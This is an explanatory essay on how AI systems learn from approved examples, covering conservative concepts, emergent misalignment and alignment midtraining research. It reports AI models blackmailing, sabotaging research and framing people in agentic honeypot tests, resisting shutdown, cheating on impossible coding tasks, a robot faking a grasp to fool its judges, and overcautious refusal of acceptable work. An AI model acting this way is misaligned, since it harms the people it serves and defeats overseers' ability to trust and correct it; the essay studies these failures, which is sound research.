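Jessica Taylor, the MIRI agenda's lead author, had earlier given a mathematical version of the idea in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*. The AI starts with files that describe the exact arrangement of atoms in each example. From these it learns *b*, a probability distribution over possible burritos. Its factory can print only some of them, which form the feasible set *f*. The AI sets the probability of everything outside *f* to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. It then picks a burrito at random from this new distribution, called *b* given *f*, or *b*|*f*.

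Picking at random already avoids one danger, because the AI isn't looking for the most extreme burrito in the category. But it creates another. Taylor's ideal learner never gives any burrito a probability of exactly zero, so if the factory can print only deadly burritos, the AI will certainly print one. Her measure of unnaturalness is meant to catch this:

$$u(f)=-\log_2 P_b(B\in f)$$

*B* is a burrito picked at random from *b*, and the result is in bits. Each additional bit means a natural burrito was half as likely to be one the factory can print.

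Suppose the learned distribution is 49.9% bean burritos, 37.6% chicken, 12.4% fish and 0.1% poisoned. These are the results for four different factories:

| The factory can print | Probability under *b* | Unnaturalness | Chance of printing poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 100% | 0 bits | 0.1% |
| Bean and poisoned | 50% | 1 bit | 0.2% |
| Fish and poisoned | 12.5% | 3 bits | 0.8% |
| Poisoned only | 0.1% | about 10 bits | 100% |

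The risk of poison at most doubles with each bit. More generally, if *c* is any measure of harm that is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{b\mid f}[c]\;\le\;2^{u(f)}\,\mathbb{E}_b[c]$$

so at 3 bits, the expected harm is at most eight times that of a burrito from *b*. Nobody has to list the poisons to get this guarantee, which makes it a lot more attractive than a growing collection of counterexamples.

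Taylor extends the measure to any way of choosing burritos by taking the logarithm of the largest ratio between a burrito's new probability and its probability under *b*. This is stricter than the KL divergence, which averages over burritos. If an AI raises the share of poisoned burritos from 0.1% to 5% and scales down the others evenly, the KL divergence is only about 0.2 bits, but Taylor's measure is 5.6 bits because poisoned burritos have become 50 times as likely.

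The guarantee compares the AI's burritos with *b*, which is only a guess about how people make burritos. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that in an unfamiliar situation, a learned imitation of people must give some probability to acts those people would never take. Staying close to the imitation therefore guarantees less than staying close to the people.

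Taylor herself points out that any new way of making burritos produces burritos that were improbable under the old ways, so the AI may be unable to make anything that isn't almost exactly like the examples. She also notes that the measure doesn't distinguish harmless novelties from dangerous ones.

Large orders are also a problem. The factory that prints fish burritos has an unnaturalness of 3 bits for a single burrito and 30 bits for ten independent picks, so the guarantee weakens from a factor of eight to a factor of about a billion. Taylor worries that a long series of burritos could reveal a lot about *f*, including any dangerous message it contains.

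She suggests also learning how whole batches of burritos vary. If one kitchen in eight made only fish burritos, ten of them in a row from the same kitchen would be unusual but hardly suspicious, and the score would go back to 3 bits.

### When more examples mean more freedom

Taylor credits another difficulty to Benja Fallenstein, also of MIRI. An owner who adds new kinds of burrito to the examples presumably wants to allow more variation, but the new examples can make the old burritos look less natural.

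Suppose the factory can print only fish and poisoned burritos, and the owner adds breakfast burritos until they make up half of the examples. If *b* follows these proportions, the probability of a burrito that the factory can print falls from 12.5% to 6.25%, and unnaturalness rises from 3 bits to 4. An AI with a limit of 3 bits would then stop making fish burritos because the owner also approved breakfast burritos.

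Taylor isn't sure that this is a problem, because the increase is small unless the owner adds a lot of examples, and the limit could rise as the set grows. In the invented example, the share of poisoned burritos under *b* also falls by half in the larger set, to 0.05%. Raising the limit to 4 bits allows a sixteenfold increase, which keeps the maximum at 0.8%. This works only if the new examples make poison less probable. If they were unusual enough to make strange ingredients more probable under *b*, raising the limit would increase the risk.

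The problem arises because the examples are used in two ways. In *b*, they represent a distribution whose shares must sum to one, so adding a new kind of burrito reduces the shares of the others. Fallenstein's owner is using them to mark the boundary of what is acceptable, and approving a breakfast burrito doesn't make a fish burrito less acceptable.

Taylor also considers learning a boundary directly, by looking for a simple set of good burritos and assuming that the examples are uniform random picks from it. She rejects this because the sampling assumption is too strong. The method would also favor burritos with simple physical structures, because there are fewer of those, so including them adds little to the size of the set. In the comments, she notes that the burritos that take the least information to describe would be small, cold and crystalline.

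### The radioactive burrito

However the AI uses its examples, they may share a feature that nobody meant to approve. Armstrong (2017), in *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, supposes that a distant gamma-ray burst has increased the amount of carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, in all food. Every example burrito has this extra radioactivity, so the AI learns it as a feature of burritos. By the time the AI starts cooking, the radiation has faded. No burrito it can make matches the examples, so *f* has zero probability and infinite unnaturalness.

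The owner then gives the AI more options. The example burritos came in tin foil, and bits of it sometimes got into the food, so *b* allows some metal. The AI can now fill a burrito with nanomachines that filter out ordinary carbon atoms, which raises the share of carbon-14 back to the level in the examples. The unnaturalness of *f* has gone down because this burrito is possible under *b*.

Taylor replied that such burritos should still be very unnatural, since natural ones don't contain nanomachines. Armstrong agreed, but said that *b* rules out every normal burrito without ruling these out. He added that he might have chosen a better example.

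Both have a point. If *b* gives the nanomachine burritos a probability of one in a trillion, their unnaturalness is about 40 bits, and an AI with a limit of 10 bits would refuse to make them. The infinite score occurs only in the story, because Taylor's ideal learner never gives a burrito a probability of zero. But an owner whose AI refuses every order may keep raising the limit until it accepts one, and the first burrito it makes could be the one with nanomachines.

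Suppose, for example, that all the manager's approved email replies date from December and apologize for Christmas delays. In March, a reply could resemble them in that respect only by inventing a delay.

### Does the AI need to be told to be careful?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) doubted that conservatism needs a special method. In a comment on Yudkowsky's page, he separated two hopes. One is that the AI will extend the concept of a burrito to new cases as its owner intended, which he felt "hopeless" about. The other is only that the AI won't make mistakes about what a particular procedure would conclude, assuming there is a procedure people could run, given enough time, to decide whether something is a burrito.

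In that second situation, Christiano argued, an AI that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" already has a reason to use it, because making things that are definitely burritos earns a high reward. Caution would come from ordinary learning, so nobody would have to build it in.

Yudkowsky found this puzzling, because it seemed easier to him to generalize cautiously from a few burritos than to define an ideal judge who could detect every poison. He also asked why a powerful AI wouldn't seize control of the reward, or use a poison that the judge's designers didn't know about.

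Christiano replied that much depends on how powerful the judge has to be. If it needs to be only modestly more powerful than the AI that makes the burritos, the task looks manageable. The judge might check just 1% of the cases, so it could use 50 times the AI's resources on each check and increase the total resources used by only half. He thought a modestly more powerful judge would probably be enough, but he wasn't certain, and he called the question the biggest open problem for his approach.

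The robot that faked its grasp fooled its judges in a minor way, in an experiment that Christiano helped describe a year later. Adding a few white lines fixed the problem, which supports his view that judges can improve. The example is less reassuring about judges who don't notice a problem.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's page made a simpler objection, that a conservative concept may just be what a classifier learns when it avoids false positives, meaning things it accepts but shouldn't. One commenter suggested counting a false positive 100 times as heavily as a false negative and adding a penalty for complexity. Yudkowsky answered that every classifier is supposed to avoid false positives, so the description is uninformative without an explanation of how to avoid them. The examples may be ambiguous in ways that nobody knows about.

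If the rule "a tortilla wrapped around organic matter" correctly separates five burritos from five other objects, it has made no false positives, so multiplying the penalty for them by 100 still leaves a total of zero. A heavier penalty doesn't prevent mistakes that don't appear in the training set.

*Open-Category Classification* proposes penalizing a category for the volume it takes up in the space of all possible inputs, including the parts that contain no examples. With this penalty, the classifier might leave out a single odd burrito to keep the category small, but as the owner adds more burritos like it, the boundary has to expand to include them. So additional examples have the effect that Fallenstein wanted. The volume is hard to measure in practice, because even at small sizes there are far too many possible images to check.

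The commenters are partly right. Someone could generate a huge number of random objects and label them "not a burrito". A heavy penalty for accepting any of them would push a classifier to keep its category small, much as a volume penalty would. Taylor and colleagues weren't sure that "conservative concepts" would turn out to be a distinct kind of concept.

### The good burritos nobody showed

A conservative AI will also refuse to make many burritos that its owner would have enjoyed. In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), Taylor accepts that the system may reject good sandwiches, as long as it avoids the riskier mistake of accepting toxic ones.

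An AI that asks about unclear cases can avoid ruling out some acceptable options. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) describes a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and has to decide whether to cook the cat. A conservative robot leaves the cat alone, while one that recognizes the ambiguity stops and asks whether cats are food.

In a method described in the MIRI talk, the AI keeps several rules that fit the examples and asks a human whenever the rules give different results. This works for some very simple sets of rules, provided the set includes the true rule. If no rule in the set accounts for iodine-131, all of them will classify the radioactive burrito as fine, and the AI won't ask.

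The theory of language generation has the same conflict. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) points out that a generator can easily avoid errors by memorizing its examples, or cover everything by allowing every possible string.

Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, ask how much breadth is possible for a generator that must eventually stop making errors. If breadth means the share of valid strings it produces, measured down a ranked list, a single generator can always guarantee half. They also study a stricter measure, which requires coverage in every sufficiently large region, so that doing well on one topic or style can't make up for neglecting another. For some collections of candidate languages, the best possible guarantee by that measure is zero, which means no generator can avoid large gaps in the worst case, where an opponent chooses the order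 of the examples.

Whether it's worth staying close to approved examples depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If all five approved burritos contain meat, a conservative AI may never make a vegetarian one, but that seems acceptable if the same caution keeps out botulinum toxin. Caution is less worthwhile for the manager's emails. A model that stays close to her twenty examples spares her a few clumsy drafts that she could have deleted in seconds, but it never writes the excellent 120-word reply that she didn't think to include.

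## The cheese experiment: one set of examples, two lessons

A conservative AI stays close to its examples partly because it doesn't know why people approved them. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling a language model the reason would change what it learns from a fixed set of examples, in this case opinions about cheese.

Suppose a developer wants a model to prefer things that ordinary people can afford, and trains it only on chats in which an assistant states preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Cream cheese is cheap and easy to find, so the chats fit what the developer wants. But it's also a staple of American supermarkets, while Brie is French, so the chats fit a preference for American things just as well. They might also reflect only the assistant's opinions about cheese.

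### Same chats, different reasons

The researchers, who work at Anthropic or in its fellowship program, started with two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a fairly small base model. For each copy they wrote a Model Spec, a document that describes how a developer wants its model to behave. Both specs contained the same cheese preferences, but one based them on affordability and the other on pro-American values.

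They then trained each copy on synthetic documents about its own spec. These included memos, research reports, blog posts and case studies, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*. This stage is called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. The model only predicts the text of the documents, as it did in pretraining, and gets no examples of an assistant at work. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on the same cheese chats.

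The researchers tested what the models had learned by asking about subjects unrelated to cheese. The answers from the model trained on the affordability documents consistently favored cheaper and more accessible things in areas such as art, literature, transportation and fashion. The model trained on the American documents gave more pro-American answers to economic and cultural questions. The results cover four training runs with different random seeds, so they don't depend on a single run.

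To test whether the documents alone were enough to produce the result, Li and colleagues also trained models on the documents followed by general instruction data, with no cheese preferences. These models extended the values to new subjects less well than models trained on both the documents and the cheese chats.

### Why the cheese still mattered

In terms of the number game, the documents changed the prior. An assistant that likes cheap things and one that likes American things would both choose cream cheese, so a thousand more chats like this wouldn't distinguish them.

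The chats still helped because they are evidence against the possibility that the assistant had neither value. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model has trained on the affordability documents and then sees two cheese preferences. An assistant with either value would be certain to show both preferences, while an assistant with neither would pick at random and show both with a probability of 1/4.

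| The assistant favors | After the documents | After two cheese preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable things | 30% | 60% |
| American things | 3% | 6% |
| Neither | 67% | 34% |

Affordability is ten times as probable as a fondness for America both before and after the cheese examples. But the probability of affordability doubles, which fits the weaker results of the models that never saw the chats.

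Training a neural network isn't the same as applying Bayes' rule. The table also omits the hypothesis that the assistant likes these particular cheeses and has no wider values, even though that hypothesis fits the chats perfectly. It's the counterpart of "2, 4, 16 and nothing else" in the number game, and it isn't obvious that training a network would make it equally unlikely.

There is other evidence that documents can change a model's behavior without demonstrations. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, even though the training had included no examples of this.

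The Decoder reports that the documents had to explicitly present the behavior as a consequence of the value, and that it wasn't enough for both to appear in the same training data. This makes sense, because someone who praises low prices in one paragraph and cream cheese in the next may like them for separate reasons.

### What a toy experiment leaves open

Li and colleagues wrote their documents to settle one ambiguity they had created themselves. Developers usually don't know which ambiguities their examples contain. The manager whose approved emails all apologize for Christmas delays could easily explain that the apologies are seasonal, but only if she had noticed them.

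Cheese is also an easy subject because nothing important conflicts with liking cream cheese. Real norms conflict all the time, for example when an honest answer would be unkind, and a spec has to explain which should win. (The same researchers also tried their method on agents facing ethical dilemmas.)

It is also unclear whether more capable models would respond the same way. In the comments on *model spec midtraining*, the forum version of the article, one reader worried that a model with a sense of itself might treat the documents as a description of what its developers want to see, and play along. One of the researchers replied that the base model has not yet learned that it is Llama when it trains on the documents, but conceded that a capable enough model might later work out that some of them were synthetic. The researcher suggested making them more realistic and diverse.

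Two other companies have tried related methods on larger models, with mixed results. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained one model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another on documents about AIs that behave badly. After further training in reasoning, the two got similar scores on most tests in realistic settings. But the documents were fictional scenarios rather than explanations of a spec, and the later training was about math, coding and similar tasks. The models therefore got documents but no equivalent of the cheese examples, which was the weaker condition for Llama too.

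Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a closer follow-up with Gemini 3 Flash. The team got useful results from midtraining only after many weeks without any. Its early models could list the intended traits when asked but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

### Too much from too little

The same team wanted a model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they fine-tuned it on conversations in which it did. Each conversation was reasonable, but the model learned far too broad a lesson and started asking all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?" If every example contains an unclear request and a clarifying question, the simpler rule "always ask" fits the examples as well as "ask when the request is unclear" does.

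In the best-known case of this kind, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models in 2025 on code with security vulnerabilities. Marks and colleagues recount that the models then wrote insecure code and also expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and that it didn't occur when the code was secure or when the training data presented the insecure code as educational.

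In a later experiment, training a model on archaic bird names led it to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. For example, it gave the number of US states as 38, which was last true in 1889.

Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of character would produce the training examples. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into a customer's code is probably malicious or careless, and someone who uses outdated bird names may well live in an earlier time. On this view, fine-tuning makes the assistant more like that character in general. This also explains why the same insecure code causes no broad misbehavior when the training prompts explicitly ask for it, since writing bad code on request is just following instructions. As in the cheese experiment, the outputs are the same, but the surrounding text changes what they are evidence of.

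Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the model's internal representations before fine-tuning to measure how far 822 test prompts were from the average training prompt. The farther a prompt was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts, so a single answer would be harder to predict. When they told a model in its prompt to be evil, distance made no difference. If fine-tuning simply swapped in an evil character, one would expect the fine-tuned and prompted models to behave more alike.

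They also rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. This reduced broad misbehavior by an average of 52.5%. A malicious character would presumably be just as malicious in either format, so the result counts against the idea that the character alone determines how far the behavior spreads. It's less of a problem for a weaker version of the idea, in which the examples suggest a character but the model adopts it mainly in situations that resemble the training data.

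Even the length of the examples can matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model's behavior almost at once. Most of this effect came from a difference in response length between the datasets. After the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, they could repeatedly push models back and forth between good and bad behavior.

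Good examples can also have such effects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, using either each question's most upvoted answer or its most downvoted. The downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. Perhaps any narrow fine-tuning weakens some of a model's earlier safety training, whatever the examples are about.

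### Can anyone see it coming?

The spread of a trained behavior to other domains is fairly regular once a developer has measured it. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one domain and measured how often each model showed the same behavior in others. They converted each rate to a position on a bell curve and plotted the rate outside the training domain against the rate inside it. For each pair of domains, the points from different models fell close to a single line.

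Models flattered people about as often outside the training domain as within it. For example, a model that learned to flatter people asking about the law flattered people asking about their finances about as often. Unsafe advice spread less. Restricting training to the last three layers of the network reduced its spread further, even when the model had learned the unsafe behavior equally well in the training domain. Common adjustments, such as changing the learning rate, usually reduced the spread only by making the model learn less. Predictions for a model left out of the calculation were much more accurate for flattery than for unsafe advice.

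This method requires someone to suspect a particular side effect and test for it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people can spot such side effects by reading the data. The researchers used automated searches to build 6,575 small datasets, most of which look fairly ordinary but cause behaviors such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. One contains everyday questions and answers, but the model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

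Ye and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to read some of these datasets and choose, from a list of eight, a behavior that each would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version of GPT-5.6 was right 86% of the time, though partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets in the study caused. Ye and colleagues deliberately looked for surprising datasets, so ordinary training data should be easier to judge. The effects were also often modest, and some disappeared when they repeated the training. Still, they cite a real case in which business-skills data made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, which Anthropic discovered only after releasing the model.

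### Does good behavior spread too?

Training a model on bad medical advice can make it behave worse in general, so training it on good medical advice might make it behave better. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations about health and rewarded good behavior in them, such as admitting uncertainty. A comparison model was trained on the usual data with the same amount of computation.

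The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and 14 of the improvements were statistically significant. On programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. The improvement on a test of general misalignment was small and could have been due to chance. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that many of the tests may depend on a common tendency toward honesty, in which case the model generalized less broadly than the change of subject suggests.

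This was reinforcement learning, so the model produced its own answers and a grader scored them, whereas the cheese models imitated supplied answers. In another experiment, with conversations from many domains, the researchers used the same conversations and changed only what the grader rewarded. Rewarding the intended traits significantly improved scores on 7 of 10 tests, while rewarding general helpfulness improved scores on none. The model that learned the intended traits also became a little more cautious, refusing 2.7% of requests in everyday chats instead of 1.5%.

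## Training on approved refusals, with and without reasons

Developers can also include their reasons in the examples. Anthropic tried this to stop its models from blackmailing people, which they sometimes did in simulations.

In these tests, a language model acts as an agent, which means that it uses software tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. For example, it might handle a fictional company's email and have a goal to pursue. Researchers plant information showing that the company plans to replace the model, or that something threatens its goal, along with an unethical way to prevent this. They call this opportunity a honeypot and count how often the model takes it, a failure they call agentic misalignment.

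According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a summary for general readers, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. In the longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mostly to the limited scope of the safety training. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats without tools, so the approved examples didn't cover a model acting on its own. The researchers suspect that the model instead continued the scenario the way a dramatic story about an AI would go. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

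### Ten thousand correct refusals

The obvious remedy was to show the model what to do in such situations. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios, then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant didn't misbehave. Its average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%, even though the training scenarios closely resembled the tests.

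They also tried selecting transcripts with the reward model from Claude's usual training. This worked even worse, probably because that model's scores were also unreliable in these situations.

The researchers then generated new responses with an added instruction telling the assistant to be honest, admit uncertainty, and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the instruction before training and, as before, kept only transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. The new responses were more likely to discuss the assistant's values, and training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%. Some of the comparisons gave similar results when repeated with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset, so the improvement didn't come from having more examples.

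A correct refusal can teach little if it doesn't show why the assistant behaved well. In some of the original transcripts, the assistant did not act on the chance to misbehave, but it may never have noticed that chance. A response that mentions the sabotage and explains why it would be wrong removes that doubt. It also works a bit like a rejected example, because it marks a specific act as unacceptable.

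However, the first set also included some reasons. Kutasov and colleagues published a sample from it in which an assistant that diagnoses damaged boats refuses to sabotage a rival system because this "would compromise my integrity and potentially create unpredictable risks". In a sample from the second set, the assistant refuses to falsify performance data, discusses its obligations at greater length, and decides to challenge the unfair performance measure through proper channels. So the comparison is between a little ethical reasoning and a lot, and the second assistant also has a better plan.

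### Advice for people with dilemmas

Even a perfect score after this training might only show that the model had learned to recognize the test. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, asks what caused an earlier outage, and suggests reserving immediate automatic action for measures that are easy to reverse.

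| Training data | Tokens | Average misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None of these datasets | – | 22% |
| Correct refusals in near-copies of the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that discuss values more | 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations almost identical to the test, even though the assistant in the advice conversations never faces a temptation of its own. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehavior. Training on refusals in near-copies of the test didn't reduce misconduct on such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone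 but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of good values, because it was also trained on near-copies of the test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that recent models from several companies, including Anthropic, still took unauthorized actions in other simulations. They searched for failures and tailored the scenarios to some of the models, so their results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

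### Did the reasons make the difference?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions, but this is hard to establish from their results because of how they produced the advice.

Claude first drafted a user's request and revised it to make it more realistic. It then wrote an answer, with instructions to follow the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out Claude's intended character and values. Finally, a new instance of Claude read the exchange alongside that part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to follow it more closely. When the researchers skipped revising the requests, misconduct was 2%, which is within the margin of error. When they skipped the final rewrite, it was 19%, hardly better than with no training on advice.

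The answers without the final rewrite also came from a model that had just read the constitution, so they presumably contained some ethical reasoning. If reasons were enough, those answers should have worked better than they did. Rewriting may have improved the reasons, but it may also have corrected bad advice, made the answers clearer or removed odd habits from the first draft, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

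Google DeepMind used a similar process for Gemini and also came to see critique and rewriting as the most important stage, although the team didn't test each stage systematically. Its tentative explanation, which doesn't involve reasons, is that criticizing an answer may be easier than writing one, because some faults only become visible once the answer is written.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the role of reasons more cheaply. They trained a small model on math solutions that put the final answer in a box, then asked it questions about other subjects. It boxed only 10.3% of those answers. When every training response also began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%.

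The control casts doubt on whether the explanation produced that result. The researchers replaced the sentence with one unrelated to boxes, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", and the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers. They can't explain this. Other irrelevant sentences had weaker effects, down to 21.5%. The relevant sentence is also really a rule, since it gives no reason for wanting a box.

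Another of their experiments comes closer to what is needed. A model wrote advice on topics such as pest control and explained it in terms of animal suffering. The researchers replaced the explanation with ordinary practical reasons but kept the recommendation. Models trained on the first version showed more concern for animals in new conversations than models trained on the second. But the test scored how much concern a response expressed, and replacing the explanations had removed much of that concern from the training data. The result may therefore show only that models imitate the text they are trained on.

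A better test would train one model on each of two equally good rewrites that recommend the same actions, one with ethical reasons and one with practical reasons, and then count how often each model does what it is tempted to do.

There is also evidence that a model learns more from a transcript than its visible actions. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on records of an AI using software tools. Some included harmful steps, such as slowing down another program without permission. Afterward, the model leaked confidential information in 24.9% of runs of an agentic misalignment test, up from 4.6%. Removing every harmful step from the records before training only lowered the rate to 24.6%. Training on records that were harmless from the start led to a rate of 15.5%.

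Dixit doesn't know what the filtered records still conveyed. It might have been the choice of tools or the order of the steps, and the test used only one prompt. But Anthropic's 10,000 refusals had also passed a filter that checked only the assistant's actions, and they came from a model that sometimes didn't refuse. If such transcripts carry traces of how a model produced them, a thorough rewrite might help by removing those traces, regardless of any reasons it adds.

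### Explaining the rules before showing the cases

Li and colleagues, who ran the cheese experiment, also tested their method on agents. They wrote a spec that explains why fear of being replaced can distort an AI's judgment and why good ends don't justify harmful means. The spec draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being shut down. They trained two models from Alibaba's Qwen family on documents about the spec, then on short conversations in which an assistant follows it. Unlike the cheese models, these were already working assistants, because they wanted to know whether the method could improve the kind of models people use.

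The main comparison was with models trained on the conversations but not the documents. In these conversations, the assistant also wrote out its reasoning before answering.

| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Including reasons in the examples helped one model a lot and the other only moderately, while adding the documents greatly improved both. Training on the documents and then on conversations without written reasoning also worked better than training only on conversations with reasoning. So it apparently matters where the reasons appear, not only whether they are included.

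The documents' advantage partly depends on having few example conversations. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B had almost no misconduct even without the documents. The documents let it reach a similar result with about a tenth as many conversations. When both versions have almost no misconduct, the test can't show whether one would do better in harder situations.

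In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, even the model trained on stories about badly behaved AIs did at least as well on every chat test, including one for blackmail, as a model trained on no such stories. OpenAI suggests that any exposure to the subject may make later training on good behavior more effective. If so, some of the benefit of explanatory documents could come from their topic rather than their explanations.

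Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, checked the agent results independently. They measured Li and colleagues' released models again and got similar figures, and they had similar success when they trained their own. (Their attempt to repeat the cheese experiment on six models was less successful, with small and inconsistent effects.)

They then replaced some of the approved conversations with ones that violated the spec. With 2% replaced (about 200 of 10,000), misconduct by Qwen2.5-32B rose from 6% to 31%. Without the documents, it rose from 44% to 65%. The documents still helped, but the bad examples undid a good part of their effect. With 20% replaced, the model misbehaved as often as it had before any of this training. Qwen3-32B was much less sensitive to the bad examples.

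Later training on harmless data can also weaken what a model has learned. De la Fuente and Conmy continued training Li and colleagues' Qwen3-32B models on generic requests unrelated to the spec. At its worst point, the model trained only on the conversations had lost 88% of its improvement, while the model also trained on the documents had lost 39%. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact figures could easily change.

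### Rules, more rules or explanations

A developer who can lengthen a spec could explain the existing rules or add more. To compare these options, Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third divided each rule into many subrules. The second and third were equally long, and the amount of training data was the same for all three.

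Explanations and subrules both reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules. Explanations and subrules differed most clearly in their effect on policy misuse, Li and colleagues' term for a model reinterpreting its own safety rules to justify something harmful. With the bare rules, this happened in 20% of cases for Qwen2.5-32B and 6% for Qwen3-32B. Subrules reduced these rates to 12% and 2%, and explanations to 2% and 0%.

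Suppose the manager with the approved emails adds the rule "never promise a delivery date". A model could follow it and still write to a customer that the parcel "should be there by lunchtime". She could add a subrule against vague estimates, then another when the model uses a phrase that the first subrule doesn't cover. If she explains that customers take time off work to wait for their parcels, the model can use that reason to judge phrases she never thought of. The rule is still needed, because a model given only the reason might make a confident guess when the parcel is nearly there.

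Documents that explain rules seem to work better when they include examples. Baines and colleagues invented a charter with seven rules for assigning crews to trading ships. They trained models on documents about all seven rules, then fine-tuned them on decisions that demonstrated only five. The models learned those five, but so did models that had never seen the documents. On the other two rules, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for the smaller Gemma 3 27B. The improvement shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two rules with descriptions.

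With an invented programming language, training on examples of some rules even made a model follow other rules less often. After training on documents about the language, the largest model followed four of its rules in 75% of test problems. This fell to 50% after fine-tuning on about a thousand examples, nearly all of them programs that demonstrated four other rules. Baines and colleagues found this surprising, but it would make sense if the model assumed strong sampling, since features missing from so many programs would then probably be rare.

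These experiments suggest that a developer should use cases, rules and reasons together and make sure that they agree. Cases show the model how to act, but even thousands of them can fail to show which features of a situation made the action right. Rules can specify those features for the situations their author foresaw, and reasons help with the others. If the cases contradict the rules and reasons, however, the model may follow the cases, even when there are only a few.

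In another version of the shipping experiment, Baines and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions that fit both the charter and the pursuit of profit. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers changed 164 of the decisions to favor profit over the charter, the model followed the charter 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its rules wouldn't have noticed the change in its decisions.

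## Showing a model sample outputs in its prompt

Most people who use a language model can't fine-tune it, so they put their examples in the prompt. This is usually enough to get a particular format, but it's much less reliable for getting outputs that vary the way the examples do. The training that turns a model into a good assistant seems to be partly responsible.

### Reminding and steering

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, distinguish two uses of examples in a prompt. Suppose a prompt contains four film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative", followed by a fifth without a label. Any modern model can already tell praise from complaint, so the examples only show it which task to do and how to format the answer. Sorensen and colleagues call this capability elicitation.

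Suppose the prompt contains a few emails by one person, and the model has to write the next one in the same style. Nothing in its training shows how this person writes, so it has to start with a wide range of possible styles and use the emails to infer which are likely. This ability is called in-context steerability, and the manager with twenty approved replies needs her model to have it.

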